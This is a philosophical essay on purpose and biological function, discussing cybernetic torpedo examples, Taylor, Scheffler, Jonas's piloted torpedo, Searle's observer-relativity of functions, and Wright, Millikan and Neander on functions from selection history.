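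But these tests would only show that the torpedo steers towards a certain kind of sound. If a ship tows a noisemaker and the torpedo blows it up, Rosenblueth and Wiener should say that the torpedo has reached its goal, although the crew that fired it would say it had been fooled. The thermostat raised the same difficulty when a candle warmed its metal strip, because we couldn't tell from its behaviour whether its goal concerned the temperature of the strip or of the room.

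Rózsahegyi accepts that the torpedo differs from an ordinary gun. A hunter's rifle works the same way whether or not a deer is in front of it, whereas the appearance of a target changes everything the torpedo does. So it isn't enough to say that both serve human aims, but she doesn't think we can leave those aims out either. The same signals can make one machine approach and another retreat, depending on each machine's internal structure, which somebody built to produce a certain result. She concludes that the final state first exists as a goal in the designer's head, and that the machine's goals make sense only as part of human activity.

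Her argument shows where the torpedo's structure came from, but as with the thermostat, it doesn't follow that the goal consists in what the designer wanted. Once the structure exists, it determines which way the torpedo turns, even if the designer has changed her mind.

In his rejoinder, Taylor said that his opponents had rebuked him "with justice" for not giving his own account of purpose, and he now gave one. He proposed that behaviour is purposeful when the thing that behaves desires some future object, event or state of affairs and believes that its behaviour will bring this about. The desire and the belief needn't be conscious. When a man's chair collapses under him, we can say that he believed it would hold, even though he had never thought about the chair.

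Taylor said he got the idea for his analysis from a similar one in Ducasse's *Explanation, Mechanism, and Teleology*. Ducasse was responding to an article by E. R. Guthrie on explanation in psychology. He agreed with Guthrie that explanations in terms of purposes are more respectable than people often think, but thought Guthrie distinguished them much too loosely from mechanical explanations.

Taylor's account deals easily with the examples that were problems for the 1943 definition. The tailor wants a pin and believes he may find one by searching, so it doesn't matter that there is no pin. The clock and the roulette wheel want nothing, so they have no purposes. An action fails when it doesn't bring about what the agent wanted. The account also explains how we know our own purposes. As Taylor pointed out, an agent doesn't have to watch what he does to work out what he is trying to do, so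 we can know some purposes without observing the act.

On this view the torpedo has a purpose only if it has desires and beliefs. Taylor's definition doesn't prove that it has none, and Rosenblueth and Wiener could ask how we know that a cat wants a mouse, if not from its behaviour. If the man's "tacit" belief about the chair is mostly a matter of how he was disposed to sit down, they could also ask why a torpedo's disposition to turn towards a sound isn't a belief about where the ship is. Taylor would presumably answer that the man can also think and the torpedo can't. But then his case depends on a theory of what desires and beliefs are, which his definition doesn't contain.

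### Scheffler's problems

The American philosopher Israel Scheffler examined the cyberneticians' definition in 1959 and again in a 1963 book. Rózsahegyi reports that Scheffler found it uses "goal" both for a final condition, such as the torpedo's touching the hull, and for the source of the signals the torpedo receives along the way. The final condition comes after the run, so only the ship can send signals during it. Scheffler concluded that on this view the goal must be an object that exists throughout the behaviour.

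Rosenblueth and colleagues had tried to avoid suggesting that the future acts on the past. They said that purposefulness, as they defined it, has nothing to do with causality, and they blamed teleology's bad reputation on the idea of a cause that comes after its effect. Scheffler's version puts causes before their effects, since the ship makes its noise before the torpedo turns. But it makes the missing pin a more serious problem, because if the goal has to be an existing object, behaviour can't have a goal when the object isn't there. Philosophers call this the problem of the missing goal-object.

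Naming the object also isn't enough to specify the goal. A torpedo that homes on a ship and a device that moves away from the ship respond to the same object, so we have to say which relation to the object the machine tends towards. Rózsahegyi therefore thinks the goal is a relation between the machine and the object, as in the original definition.

Philosophers also associate Scheffler with the problem of multiple goals. A machine's behaviour usually fits more than one goal, and we need a reason to choose between them. The torpedo that steers towards a ship also steers towards its propellers, noise, captain and wake. These all turn with the ship, so the torpedo's corrections bring it closer to each of them.

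We can separate some of these possible goals by experiment. If the captain leaves in a lifeboat, the torpedo doesn't follow him. With a noisemaker away from the ship, we can test whether the torpedo follows the noise or the ship. But suppose there are two equally loud ships, one on each side, and a small wave tips the torpedo towards the left-hand one, which it sinks. If the wave had come from the other side, the torpedo would have sunk the other ship. We could say that it had two goals and reached one, that its goal was always the left-hand ship, or that its goal was to hit some ship or other. We can't choose between these descriptions by looking at the torpedo's path.

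### Putting the target inside the machine

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observes that Taylor and Scheffler mainly attacked the cyberneticians' "black box" approach, which ignores what is inside a machine, and their use of the word "teleological". Neither side objected much to the idea of feedback itself, so someone could keep that idea and also examine what is inside the machine.

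In *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978), William Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, lists four blunders that delayed the revolution cybernetics had promised in that field. One was the failure to describe control from the point of view of the behaving system. Describing a torpedo this way might mean starting with the sensor reading that the machine controls instead of the ship that we see.

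Suppose we say that a machine has a goal if one of its parts sets a target value for some reading, the machine compares the actual reading with that target, and the difference drives a correction. Imagine that the torpedo contains a dial set to 0°. A sensor measures the angle between the torpedo's nose and the direction of the loudest sound, a circuit subtracts the dial setting from that angle, and the result controls the rudder.

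This definition excludes the lighthouse, the broken clock, the weighted roulette wheel, the compass and the stream, because none of them compares a reading with a set value. It also answers Scheffler's question about what guides the behaviour, since the dial is there from the start and nothing has to act from the future. The definition still applies to a torpedo in an empty sea, because the torpedo has its target value whether or not there is a ship nearby.

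The definition also handles the steering arithmetic better. When *k* is 2.5, the reading gets further and further from the dial setting, so the run goes wrong by a standard inside the torpedo. But this may not be the standard we care about. Suppose a factory worker sets the dial to 90° by mistake. The torpedo will keep a stationary ship exactly to one side and circle it at a constant distance until the fuel runs out. Anyone at the factory would call the torpedo defective, even though its reading matches its target value. The definition covers only differences between the reading and the setting, so it gives us no way to count the setting itself as wrong.

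The target value reduces the problem of multiple goals but doesn't solve it. It specifies an angle to a sound, which rules out the captain and the wake as goals, but also rules out the ship. A torpedo that hits a noisemaker has done everything its target value requires. To say that it was trying to hit a ship, we need a reason to treat the angle to a sound as representing the direction of a ship, and the dial doesn't provide one.

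It is also unclear which machines have a target value. Suppose another torpedo has no dial. Its left microphone pushes the rudder one way, its right microphone pushes it the other way, and the torpedo goes straight when the pushes balance. It could follow the same path as the first torpedo. If we say that its target value is "no difference between the microphones", because that is where the rudder settles, we are again inferring the target from the behaviour. By that standard a compass needle has a target value too, since it also settles where the forces on it balance. If we say instead that the second torpedo has no target value, then only the first has a goal, although nobody could tell them apart by watching. Rosenblueth and Wiener couldn't accept this, because they held that a purpose must be recognizable from the act.

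I think the second answer is better for someone who wants goals to be independent of observers, even though it means giving up the 1943 method. How a machine is wired is a fact about the machine that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting its path. But this gives the machine a goal only in the thin sense that we considered for thermostats. It doesn't supply the desire that Taylor requires, and a dial set to 0° doesn't look much like a desire.

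### The four questions

Engineers designed the torpedo's steering, and a crew chose when and where to fire it. Neither chose its path, which depended on what the target ship did.

The torpedo's goal-directed behaviour would continue after everyone who knew about it had died. If the war ended during its run, it would still turn towards a passing ferry. But it is much less clear that the torpedo would still be *for* sinking enemy warships, for the same reasons that it was unclear what the thermostat in the empty house was for.

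There are at least two standards of failure. One is the target value, if the torpedo has one, and another is what the crew wanted. A torpedo that turns round and sinks the submarine that fired it has steered perfectly by the first standard but failed disastrously by the second.

The torpedo blows itself up if it hits the ship, and it may lie intact on the seabed for decades if it misses. Neither outcome seems to make it better or worse off.

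## The piloted torpedo: Hans Jonas on serving and having a purpose

Taylor thought only things with desires have purposes, but he didn't say what a thing must be like to want something. The philosopher Hans Jonas tried to answer that question. Jonas was a German Jew who studied under Martin Heidegger in the 1920s, left Germany before the Second World War and later settled in North America. He published *A Critique of Cybernetics* in the journal *Social Research* in 1953 and reprinted it in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). As Sachs explains in *Naturalized Teleology*, Jonas left it to specialists to judge cybernetics as a branch of engineering. He objected to the larger claim that the same few concepts literally explain machines, animals and human thought.

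### Death as the goal of life

The 1943 article defined a goal as a certain kind of final condition. Jonas replied that if a goal is just the state in which a motion ends, then death is the goal of life. A rabbit that runs from a fox, finds food and digs a burrow would have death as its goal the whole time, because its movements finally stop when it dies.

The cyberneticians could answer that the rabbit's corrections all keep it away from death, for as long as its feedback works. It runs when it hears the fox and goes underground when it is cold. This is a good answer, but it gives up the idea that a goal is a final condition, because a rabbit whose goal is to stay alive never reaches a stage at which it has finished doing so.

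Jonas also asked where a homing torpedo's purpose could be located. No microphone, motor or wire has the purpose of hitting a ship, so if the torpedo has that purpose, the purpose must belong to the whole. In a passage that Nahas quotes, Jonas says the cyberneticians have to locate it in "the receptor plus the effector plus the coupling" and in how the whole system is organized.

### The pilot and his replacement

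If a man sits inside the torpedo, listening to the propellers through the microphones and moving the rudder with a lever, Jonas says the purpose is plainly the pilot's. The torpedo is more complicated than a rowing boat, but he uses it in the same way, and nobody would say that he and the torpedo have merged into a single being that wants to hit a ship.

Jonas then imagines replacing the pilot with a device that moves the rudder just as the pilot would have. The torpedo follows the same path, but the device, like the microphones, has no purpose of its own. Jonas finds it absurd that replacing the only part that had a purpose with one that has none should suddenly give the whole torpedo a purpose.

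A cybernetician might say instead that the device takes over the pilot's purpose along with his job. According to Nahas, Jonas would reply that the pilot kept the torpedo pointed at the ship as a means to something else, such as winning the war, so his purpose was more than a connection between what he heard and how he moved the lever. If we describe only his inputs and outputs, we leave out this further end and take it for granted that he has one.

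### The commander

Jonas allows that a cybernetic description of the pilot is sometimes more appropriate. Suppose a commander orders him to hit the third ship in a convoy. To the commander, the pilot is a guidance device made of flesh. The pilot receives the order and moves the rudder, and the commander needn't care why he obeys. Jonas says the pilot is then acting as a robot, a word from the Czech *robota*, meaning forced labour.

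But the commander's point of view doesn't get rid of purposes, because we still have to explain why he wants the ship sunk. If he is obeying an admiral, we have to explain what the admiral wants, and so on until we reach somebody with an end that nobody else gave him. Jonas calls such ends "ultimate concerns". The pilot has some too, although the commander ignores them. Wanting to protect his family, for example, may lead the pilot to obey or to desert.

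Jonas concludes that cybernetics confuses serving a purpose with having one. The pilot serves the commander's purpose and also has purposes of his own, while the automatic torpedo only serves a purpose. The difference is easy to miss because we say that both the pilot and the torpedo "seek" the ship. Jonas complains that the vocabulary of cybernetics makes it easy to switch back and forth between talking about an artifact and talking about its maker.

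The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem's history of machines fits this diagnosis. Nahas reports that, for Canguilhem, people who worked pulleys and other simple machines by hand could see that the machines were extensions of the human body. Once machines stored their own energy and could run with nobody at the controls, people could forget how much the machines depended on living things.

The chain of command shows that somebody must have purposes that don't come from someone else, but not who. By itself, then, it can't rule out that a torpedo has some too. Jonas still needs to say what distinguishes the pilot from the device that replaces him.

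### The tremor

Jonas also discusses the cyberneticians' comparison between the machine that overshoots a light and a patient whose hand swings about when he tries to drink. He accepts that the movements look alike but thinks the failures are different. The patient who spills his water misses his own goal, whatever anyone else wants. The machine misses our goal, and it would not have failed if we had wanted it to swing.

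Nahas adds that the patient reaches for the glass to quench his thirst, so he will try to compensate for the tremor. He might hold the glass in both hands, use a straw or ask a nurse for help, whereas the overshooting machine only corrects its last correction. Canguilhem, who had medical training, thought such coping was part of being ill. On his view, there is illness because people feel sick, not because doctors tell them they are, and a sick person is already adapting to narrower limits.

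An engineer could give the machine some of this flexibility by adding a second circuit that detects when the swings are growing and makes each turn smaller until the machine settles on the light. The machine would then have changed its means, but we could still ask whose goal the new means served. Jonas's distinction therefore depends on the patient's thirst, since flexibility alone can't support it.

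A medical test shows the difference between serving a purpose and having one. Suppose a neurologist asks a patient to touch his nose. The patient doesn't care about touching his nose, and the neurologist only wants to see how much his hand shakes, so the test works even if he misses and touches his cheek. The patient serves the neurologist's purpose because he has one of his own, perhaps to get a diagnosis. A machine on a test bench also serves the engineer's purpose, but it doesn't need a reason of its own to take part.

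### Need

According to Jonas, living things act from need, and they have needs because they must keep renewing themselves by replacing the energy and material they use up. A torpedo can lie in a storeroom for ten years and still be the same torpedo, but an organism continues to exist only through its own activity. A dog whose body stopped all activity for an hour would be dead. In a 1968 essay, Jonas writes that "to be" is the organism's intrinsic goal.

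Need also explains why an animal treats some objects as goals. A hungry cat chases a mouse, but a cat that has just eaten may watch it go by, even though the same light reaches its eyes. Jonas held that hunger, fear or some other concern comes between what an animal perceives and what it does. The torpedo has no such concern between its microphones and its rudder. It turns towards propellers because its builders connected the parts that way.

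Self-renewal alone doesn't seem to be enough for need in Jonas's sense. A candle flame draws in wax and oxygen and goes out without them, but few people would say it minds going out. Constant activity may not be necessary for life, since a frozen embryo does almost nothing for years and can still grow into a child. Jonas could say that the embryo counts as living because it can resume its activity. The flame is harder for him, because to exclude it he has to say that an organism is concerned to go on existing, as well as dependent on supplies.

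Jonas and Searle agree that the torpedo's purpose is ours. Searle thinks only things with minds have purposes of their own, but Jonas thinks every organism does, including an amoeba, and he ascribes some kind of inner life to all of them.

### The scientist's own purposes

Jonas also accuses the cyberneticians of exempting themselves from their theory. They may describe a colleague's behaviour in terms of signals and feedback, but if asked why they took up cybernetics, they will probably answer that they wanted to understand something or to be useful. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, find in Jonas's work the more general argument that anyone who denies that purposes are real commits a "performative self-contradiction", because arguing for a view is itself purposeful.

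This is a strong objection to the view that there are no purposes, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow believed that purposes were real. Wiener could consistently have said that his own writing was purposeful behaviour with feedback, because he compared each draft with what he wanted to say and revised it. Jonas could still ask why Wiener wanted to say it, and feedback doesn't explain that.

Some later cyberneticians tried to include themselves in what they studied. Nahas describes how the anthropologist Margaret Mead proposed in 1968 that the new American Society for Cybernetics organize itself on cybernetic principles. Her proposal helped start "second-order cybernetics", which studied observers as well as the systems they observe. But the movement never produced an account of purpose comparable to the 1943 one.

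### Does the replacement argument work?

Jonas's argument about replacing the pilot seems to go like this. The hull, the microphones and the motors had no purpose while the pilot was aboard. The device that replaces him has no purpose either. Therefore the torpedo as a whole has no purpose.

If this is the argument, it commits the fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must lack whatever its parts lack. A house keeps out the rain even though no single brick does. None of the billions of neurons in the pilot's brain wants to hit a ship or get home for dinner, so if the argument showed that the torpedo had no purpose, it would show the same about the pilot. It would also refute Jonas's own view of organisms, since no molecule in an amoeba needs food.

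Jonas could answer that he isn't arguing from the parts. The cyberneticians say the torpedo's purpose depends on the feedback loop between the microphones and the rudder. This loop already existed when the pilot was aboard, but it ran through his ears and hands. If the loop didn't give the whole torpedo a purpose then, it is hard to see why it would when it runs through a metal box.

This argument doesn't commit the fallacy, but it assumes that the torpedo and pilot together had no goal. Suppose the pilot thinks he is in a simulator and is trying to beat a friend's score. He has no wish to hit a real ship, yet whenever the ship outside changes course, the torpedo turns to follow it. Something other than the pilot's desire tends towards the ship. We can say that the torpedo and pilot together have a goal in the thin sense that a thermostat has one, without supposing that they form a single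 being that wants something. Jonas's argument therefore gives little reason to deny thin goals, but it counts against the idea that a feedback loop is enough to give a system its own purpose, an end that matters to the system itself.

He could also answer that neurons belong to a living body, which has to find food and avoid injury to survive, while a torpedo's parts don't belong to anything that has to keep itself going. This would explain how purposeless cells can make up a pilot with purposes while microphones and motors make up only a tool. But then his reason for denying that the torpedo has purposes is the theory that purposes come from need, and the story about the pilot only illustrates that theory. People who don't already accept the theory might not find it absurd that the torpedo acquires a purpose when the pilot leaves.

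### Knowing life by being alive

The theory of need depends on how we know that other organisms are concerned about anything. Elsewhere in *The Phenomenon of Life*, Jonas imagines an observer without a body who knows all the laws of physics and nothing else. This observer could account for every particle that entered or left a dog, but would have no reason to think of the dog as one individual that was keeping itself alive. We have a reason because we are living bodies and know from our own experience what it is to be hungry. Jonas concludes that "life can be known only by life."

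The argument of the essay on cybernetics depends on something like this sentence, though the essay doesn't contain it. If we ignore what we know from our own case, an amoeba's need for food looks much like a flame's need for wax. The amoeba is more complicated and better at finding what it needs, but a physicist could describe both differences without mentioning concern.

Villalobos and Ward, in *Lived experience and cognitive science*, object that Jonas's attitude to living things is anthropomorphic, because he credits every organism with an early form of concern for its own preservation. They think this makes his work a poor basis for a science of the mind. Hverven and Netland defend him by arguing that scientists exclude purposes from nature as a matter of method and haven't discovered that there are none. They also think it plausible that other organisms are continuous with us, and they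 stress that Jonas relies on encounters with actual living things as well as on introspection. But they accept that he has a problem, because he understands the inner lives of other organisms in terms of how far they are identical with human life. *Encounter and Otherness*, a critical reading of Jonas on metabolism, argues that the charge of projection is partly misguided but exposes ambiguities in what he says about encounters with living things.

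Even if Jonas is right about how we recognize life, this doesn't help him much against machines, because a thing could have purposes that we are unable to recognize. If we need to resemble a thing to know that it is concerned about anything, then our failure to find concern in a torpedo is weak evidence that there is none. We might be in the same position as the bodiless physicist looking at the dog. Jonas's better argument is that, as we know from its construction, the torpedo doesn't have to do anything to stay in existence.

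### Sachs and Nahas on what to keep

Sachs accepts Jonas's criticism of cybernetics that the feedback in a guided missile can't explain why animals act from need. However, he doesn't think a science of purpose should rest on phenomenology, the study of experience from the first-person point of view. He thinks biology can explain need instead.

Sachs argues that there are different kinds of causal circle. In a guided missile, signals travel round a structure that stays as it was built. In a living cell, the circle maintains the structure itself, because the parts maintain one another and together take in the energy they need. Philosophers of biology call this closure of constraints. The cell is partly protected from changes outside it but can't survive without supplies, which is what Jonas meant by an organism's "needful freedom". So Sachs thinks Jonas was right about the torpedo but wrong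 to suppose that no causal circle could explain purpose.

Sachs admits in a footnote that this approach arguably shows only which kind of circular causation purposes depend on, not how purposes arise from it. Nahas describes a case that makes this a serious worry. In 1972 the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described organisms as systems that continually produce themselves, which is close to Jonas's own picture. But they concluded that talk of purpose was dispensable, because it didn't refer to any process in the organism. Varela changed his mind late in life, after reading Jonas. His theory of how organisms work stayed the same, but he had come to accept Jonas's argument from our own experience. So it may be hard to give up that argument, as Sachs wants to, and still conclude that anything matters to a cell.

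Nahas also has doubts about basing purposes on inner experience, but he applies Jonas's criticism much more widely, arguing that every attempt to understand the purposes of organisms by modelling them on artifacts must fail. He criticizes, among others, the evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr, who was himself a critic of the cyberneticians. Mayr pointed out that feedback helps a torpedo reach its target but that a naval officer chooses the target. He thought that a genetic program sets an organism's goals, as the officer sets the torpedo's.

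Nahas replies that a program is another artifact and gets its purpose from a programmer. To say that natural selection wrote the genetic program treats evolution as an agent, which it isn't. He also asks what it would mean for the program itself to go wrong. If the program sets the organism's goal, a mutation that changes the program gives the organism a new goal, even if the result is disastrous for it. The torpedo with its dial wrongly set to 90° raised the same difficulty.

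This is a good objection to Mayr, but Nahas goes further and concludes that a model based on artifacts can only ever explain borrowed purposes, because artifacts have borrowed purposes by definition. That doesn't seem to follow, because a model may resemble a thing in some respects and not in others. Engineers build pumps, and doctors can learn from a pump how blood flows without concluding that somebody built the heart. Similarly, an artifact might share with organisms whatever gives them their purposes, and the fact that somebody designed it wouldn't settle whether it did. Nahas could fairly reply that nobody has found this feature in a torpedo or a thermostat. On Jonas's account, the feature to look for is need, and whether anyone could build a machine that has needs is a further question.

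### The four questions

The commander orders the pilot to sink the ship, but the pilot has his own reasons for obeying. Without a pilot aboard, only people such as the commander and the engineers have reasons for the torpedo's run.

If the commander and the rest of the navy disappeared while the pilot was under water, the pilot would still want to hit the ship, though he might stop wanting to once he learned what had happened. An automatic torpedo would also carry on towards the ship, but news that the war was over would make no difference to it.

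If the pilot secretly sympathizes with the enemy and steers wide on purpose, the commander's plan fails and the pilot's succeeds. An automatic torpedo may also miss, because of a fault or a wrong setting, but in Jonas's view it never misses in order to get something it wants instead.

If the piloted torpedo hits the ship, the explosion destroys the hull, which is a loss to the navy, and kills the pilot, which is a loss to the pilot himself.

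## The heart: whether biological functions are also observer-relative

Jonas thought that organisms have purposes and that machines only serve them. Searle did not distinguish organisms from machines in this way, because he held that even the heart's function of pumping blood depends on observers. Few philosophers of biology agree with him, and Gouvea describes the opposite view as the current orthodoxy.

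Nobody designed hearts. If hearts have the function of pumping blood regardless of what anyone thinks, then functions don't always come from observers, and Searle needs a further reason to say that a machine's functions always do.

### Pumping and thumping

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise. Physiologists can establish both facts, and also that the pumping helps keep the animal alive. Searle considers all of this intrinsic to nature. But he thinks we add something that isn't in nature when we say the *function* of the heart is to pump, because we are then judging the pumping by a value, survival, which we take for granted in biology.

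To show that assigning a function presupposes a value, Searle imagines changing the value. If we thought the most important thing in the world was to glorify God by making thumping noises, we would say that the heart's function was to thump and that noisier hearts were better. If we valued death above everything else, we would say that cancer had the function of speeding it up. In both cases, the causal facts in physiology textbooks would stay the same.

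Searle also points out that when we talk about functions, we use terms such as "malfunction", "heart disease" and "a better heart". We call one stone better than another only when we want to use it for something, such as a paperweight. Similarly, he says that policemen and professors have functions but human beings as such don't, unless we see them as part of a larger system in which, for example, they serve God.

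He accepts that we discover functions, as when physiologists found out that a reflex linking the inner ear to the eyes is for keeping the image on the retina steady. But in his view they could discover this only because they already assumed that survival and reproduction are good for an animal, and the only new facts they found were about causes. He calls functions like these "nonagentive" because they don't depend on anyone's putting the thing to use. A heart carries on when nobody is paying attention, unlike a bathtub, which generally needs people to go on using it as one.

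Searle turns this into a dilemma for anyone who defines "function". If the definition refers only to causes, pumping is one effect of the heart among many, and we can't explain why a heart that doesn't pump is defective. If the definition instead refers to life or health as something worth having, it includes a value that we hold, and functions are observer-relative.

The first half of the dilemma adapts an argument by the English philosopher G. E. Moore, who pointed out that if someone defines "good" as "pleasant", we can still sensibly ask whether pleasant things are good. Searle asks a similar question about any causal definition of function: "What is so functional about functions, so defined?" His opponents have to find something in nature, other than a mind's preferences, that distinguishes pumping from the heart's other effects.

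### Oars and the substitution test

Searle has another argument, which he thinks may be decisive. If two expressions refer to the same thing, we can usually swap them without making a true sentence false. "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" remains true if we replace the name with "Samuel Clemens". But "Tom believes that Mark Twain was born in Missouri" may become false, because Tom may never have heard of Clemens. Philosophers call sentences in which such a swap can turn truth into falsehood "intensional", with an "s". Sentences about what people believe or want are typically intensional.

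According to Searle, replacing a term with another term for the same thing can make a true statement about functions false, but not a true statement about causes. Oars are for rowing, and he describes rowing as pressing against water by means of a fixed fulcrum, yet he denies that oars are for pressing against water in this way. He takes this as a clue that functions, unlike causes, depend on observers.

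The two descriptions of rowing don't pick out quite the same activity. Someone working the handle of a village pump also presses against water by means of a fixed fulcrum, but she isn't rowing. A better example might avoid this problem. The more serious problem is that sentences can fail the test without being about anyone's state of mind. For example, eight is necessarily greater than seven, and eight is the number of planets in the solar system, but the number of planets isn't necessarily greater than seven, since there might have been only five.

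Explanations can also fail the substitution test. Suppose a bridge fell down because its bolts had rusted, and Mrs Jones had complained about the rusting in a letter to the council. It sounds wrong to say that the bridge fell down because what Mrs Jones complained about had happened, since this suggests that her complaint had something to do with the collapse. White's *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation* examines Searle's similar argument that computation is observer-relative, and concludes that the intensionality of explanatory language doesn't justify inferring observer-relativity. Gouvea also doubts that the test supports Searle's view of biological functions.

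If "the heart is for pumping" partly explains why animals have hearts, we should expect it to fail the substitution test for the same reason the sentence about the bridge does. The test would then show that function statements are explanations, but not what makes them true.

### Functions relative to a goal

The functions we attribute to things don't follow our values very closely. A doctor treating malaria wants the parasites in her patient's blood to die, but she can still say that one of their parts is for entering red blood cells, and she may hope that a drug will make it malfunction.

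Searle's account allows for this case. He says that money would have the hidden function of preserving the power relationships in society if it had that effect and the effect served some purpose, "even if it is not a teleology shared by the speaker". So the doctor can adopt the parasite's survival as a standard without caring about it. But then it is unclear what value she has added to the facts, since she seems to be saying only that the parasite depends on this part to survive.

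In *How Objective Are Biological Functions?*, Weber develops this thought into a reply to Searle. He argues that a statement about a function is incomplete until it relates four things: a part, an activity of the part, a system that contains the part, and a goal state of that system. For example, "the heart's function in a mammal, with respect to survival, is to pump blood" means that the mammal's capacity to survive depends on the heart's pumping. Similarly, "Leeds is to the north" is neither true nor false until we say what it is north of, but "Leeds is north of London" is true whatever we care about.

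Weber accepts for the sake of argument that values depend on minds. Our values explain why biologists want to know what keeps animals alive, but he thinks Searle confuses what makes a statement worth knowing with what makes it true. If nobody valued survival, the statement about the mammal's heart might interest no one, but it would still be true.

Weber also disagrees with Searle about what talk of functions adds to talk of causes. The heart's pumping is part of what the circulatory system's capacity to carry oxygen consists in, so it doesn't exactly cause that capacity. In other cases, the goal state may depend on the part's activity in some other way. He thinks we need the word "function" to generalize over these cases. The word "cause" is useful in a similar way, even though "Billy caused the window to shatter" tells us no more than "Billy shattered the window".

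Weber's analysis allows a huge number of functions, because almost any state of a system could be the goal. A tumour has a function if the goal is an early death, and the heart's function is to thump if the goal is for the chest to make a noise that a doctor can hear. Weber accepts this and says that only a few of these functions are scientifically interesting.

Searle could accept Weber's analysis too. He denied that nature favours survival over noise as a goal, but he never denied that survival depends on pumping or that the noise depends on thumping. Weber's analysis treats the two effects alike until somebody chooses a goal, yet when we say that the heart is for pumping and *not* for thumping, we don't seem to be leaving the goal open. The analysis also gives us little help with malfunction, since Weber doesn't think biological functions involve any norm beyond the fact that a part may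 fail to do what it is disposed to do. To disagree with Searle more fully, we would need some fact that makes pumping the heart's function before anyone chooses a goal.

### Functions from history

Many philosophers have looked for this fact in the heart's past. The American philosopher Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that the function of X is Z if two conditions hold:

1. X is there because it does Z.
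2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

Thumping is a consequence of the heart's being there, so it meets the second condition. But thumping isn't why animals have hearts, so it fails the first. In *Functions*, Godfrey-Smith (1993) marked the twentieth anniversary of Wright's article by crediting it with reorienting the whole debate. He described much of the later work as a refinement of Wright's idea.

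The first condition needs some care, because what a heart does today can't explain how that heart came to exist. But a dog born this year has a heart because the pumping of earlier hearts helped its ancestors survive and have young that inherited hearts. "It" in Wright's formula therefore has to refer to a kind of thing, whose earlier members did something that explains why later ones exist.

The American philosopher Ruth Millikan made this explicit in a 1984 book and restated it in a 1989 paper, *In Defense of Proper Functions*. By her definition, an item has a "proper function" F if it meets one of two conditions. The first is that it was copied from earlier items that performed F partly because of the copied features, and that it exists because they performed F. The second is that it was produced by a device that has F as its own proper function and normally performs F by producing such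 items. When a chameleon sits on an unfamiliar rock, its skin may take on a pattern that no chameleon has had before. Although the pattern is new, the mechanism that produced it has a history, so the pattern has the derived proper function of hiding the chameleon on that rock.

Millikan calls this summary "extremely rough and ready". The full version takes two chapters of her book, partly because she has to say what counts as a copy.

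In 1991 the philosopher Karen Neander gave a version just for biology. In her version, the proper function of a part is whatever parts of that type did that helped an organism's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so caused natural selection to favour the genes for that part. Neander meant this to describe what modern biologists mean by "function", whereas Millikan was introducing a technical term of her own.

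Searle objects that these accounts count too many things as functions. Colds spread germs and wouldn't exist if they didn't, so the accounts seem to imply that spreading germs is a function of colds. Millikan and Neander could answer that the virus gets copied, but a cold isn't a copied part of anything. If viruses left more descendants because they made people sneeze, then making people sneeze may well be a function of something in the virus, which sounds much less odd than saying that colds have a function.

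### Why hearts spread: an example

To see how history could pick out pumping when the heart always does both things, imagine some small sea creatures that can live without hearts because oxygen seeps in through their skin. One in ten has inherited a simple heart, which pumps and thumps. Each creature lives for one season, has young without mating, and passes on its heart or its lack of one. Suppose these are the average numbers of young that survive to have young of their own:

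| The creature's heart | Surviving young |
|---|---|
| Pumps and thumps | 3 |
| Pumps silently | 3 |
| Thumps without pumping | 2 |
| No heart | 2 |

At first, only the creatures in the top and bottom rows exist, and one in ten has a heart. For every ten creatures, the one with a heart leaves 3 young and the other nine leave 18 in total, so in the next generation 3 out of 21, or about 14%, have hearts. The proportion reaches about 46% after five generations, 87% after ten and 98% after fifteen.

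Someone who only counted the creatures couldn't tell which effect of the heart was responsible, because every heart that pumped also thumped. It is still a fact that hearts spread because they pumped, as the two middle rows show. If a biologist padded some of the hearts so that they made no noise, those creatures would still average three young. If she damaged the valves of others so that the blood sloshed back and forth but the noise continued, they would average two.

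This would be true whatever the biologist valued. Even if she belonged to the sect that glorifies God by thumping, she would get the same numbers. She could value the thumping, but she would be wrong to think it was the reason hearts had spread.

The example simplifies how evolution works. Selection usually acts on differences between better and worse versions of a part, and the rivals of an early animal with a heart probably had weaker pumps rather than none. This doesn't affect the point about thumping, since the table would still work if its bottom row described a weak heart. But it suggests that selection gives a better explanation of why hearts pump as well as they do than of why hearts exist at all.

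### Malfunction and "ought"

Suppose that in the twentieth generation a creature hatches with leaky heart valves, so its heart beats but doesn't pump. By Millikan's definition, the heart still has the proper function of pumping, since it is a copy of earlier hearts and exists because they pumped. It therefore malfunctions, even though there is no observer in the sea to judge it.

On accounts such as Millikan's, the standard for judging a leaky heart comes from what other hearts did in the past, so it applies even though the leaky heart never behaves like them. The cyberneticians had no such standard for the torpedo that swung more and more widely, because they looked only at its behaviour. Searle concedes that accounts like Millikan's allow a thing to have a function it doesn't carry out, but he still thinks they leave out what makes this a failure.

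The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies doubted even the part that Searle concedes. In *Malfunctions* (2000) and *Norms of Nature* (2001), he argued that if selection explains what a kind of part is for, the kind should include only parts that have the capacity selection favoured. Selection favoured hearts that could pump, so on this view the leaky heart, which can't, doesn't belong to the kind. A thing can't be a defective member of a kind it doesn't belong to, so the leaky heart wouldn't count as malfunctioning.

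One reply, based on Millikan's definition, is that the leaky heart belongs with other hearts because of its descent, not its abilities. Genes inherited from animals with hearts built it in much the same way as they built the others. But descent from things that did something can't be enough to give a part that function. Whales have small pelvic bones that descend from the hips of four-legged animals, and nobody thinks these bones malfunction because whales can't walk. The usual answer is that only fairly recent selection counts, and selection stopped favouring walking in whales tens of millions of years ago. That seems reasonable, though it leaves no precise point at which the bones stopped being for walking.

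If this reply works, history gives us a standard that a part can fail to meet. It is harder to show that the part *ought* to meet it. Suppose a family has run a bakery for five generations, and each generation could afford to raise the next because it baked good bread. The youngest daughter can't bake. Her ancestors' baking explains why she exists, and she fails to meet the standard it sets, but it doesn't follow that she ought to bake or that there is anything wrong with her.

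We don't react to the leaky heart in the same way, perhaps because we think the animal is worse off without a working heart. Searle claims that we supply this value, but the animal might supply it instead. Nahas argues that a part has a function when it contributes to an agent's goal by taking part in a goal-directed activity, and he counts organisms as agents. On this view, a dog's heart is for pumping because the dog is trying to live, whatever we think about dogs. Searle could partly agree, since he thinks dogs have real desires, but he wouldn't extend this to oak trees, whose parts also have functions.

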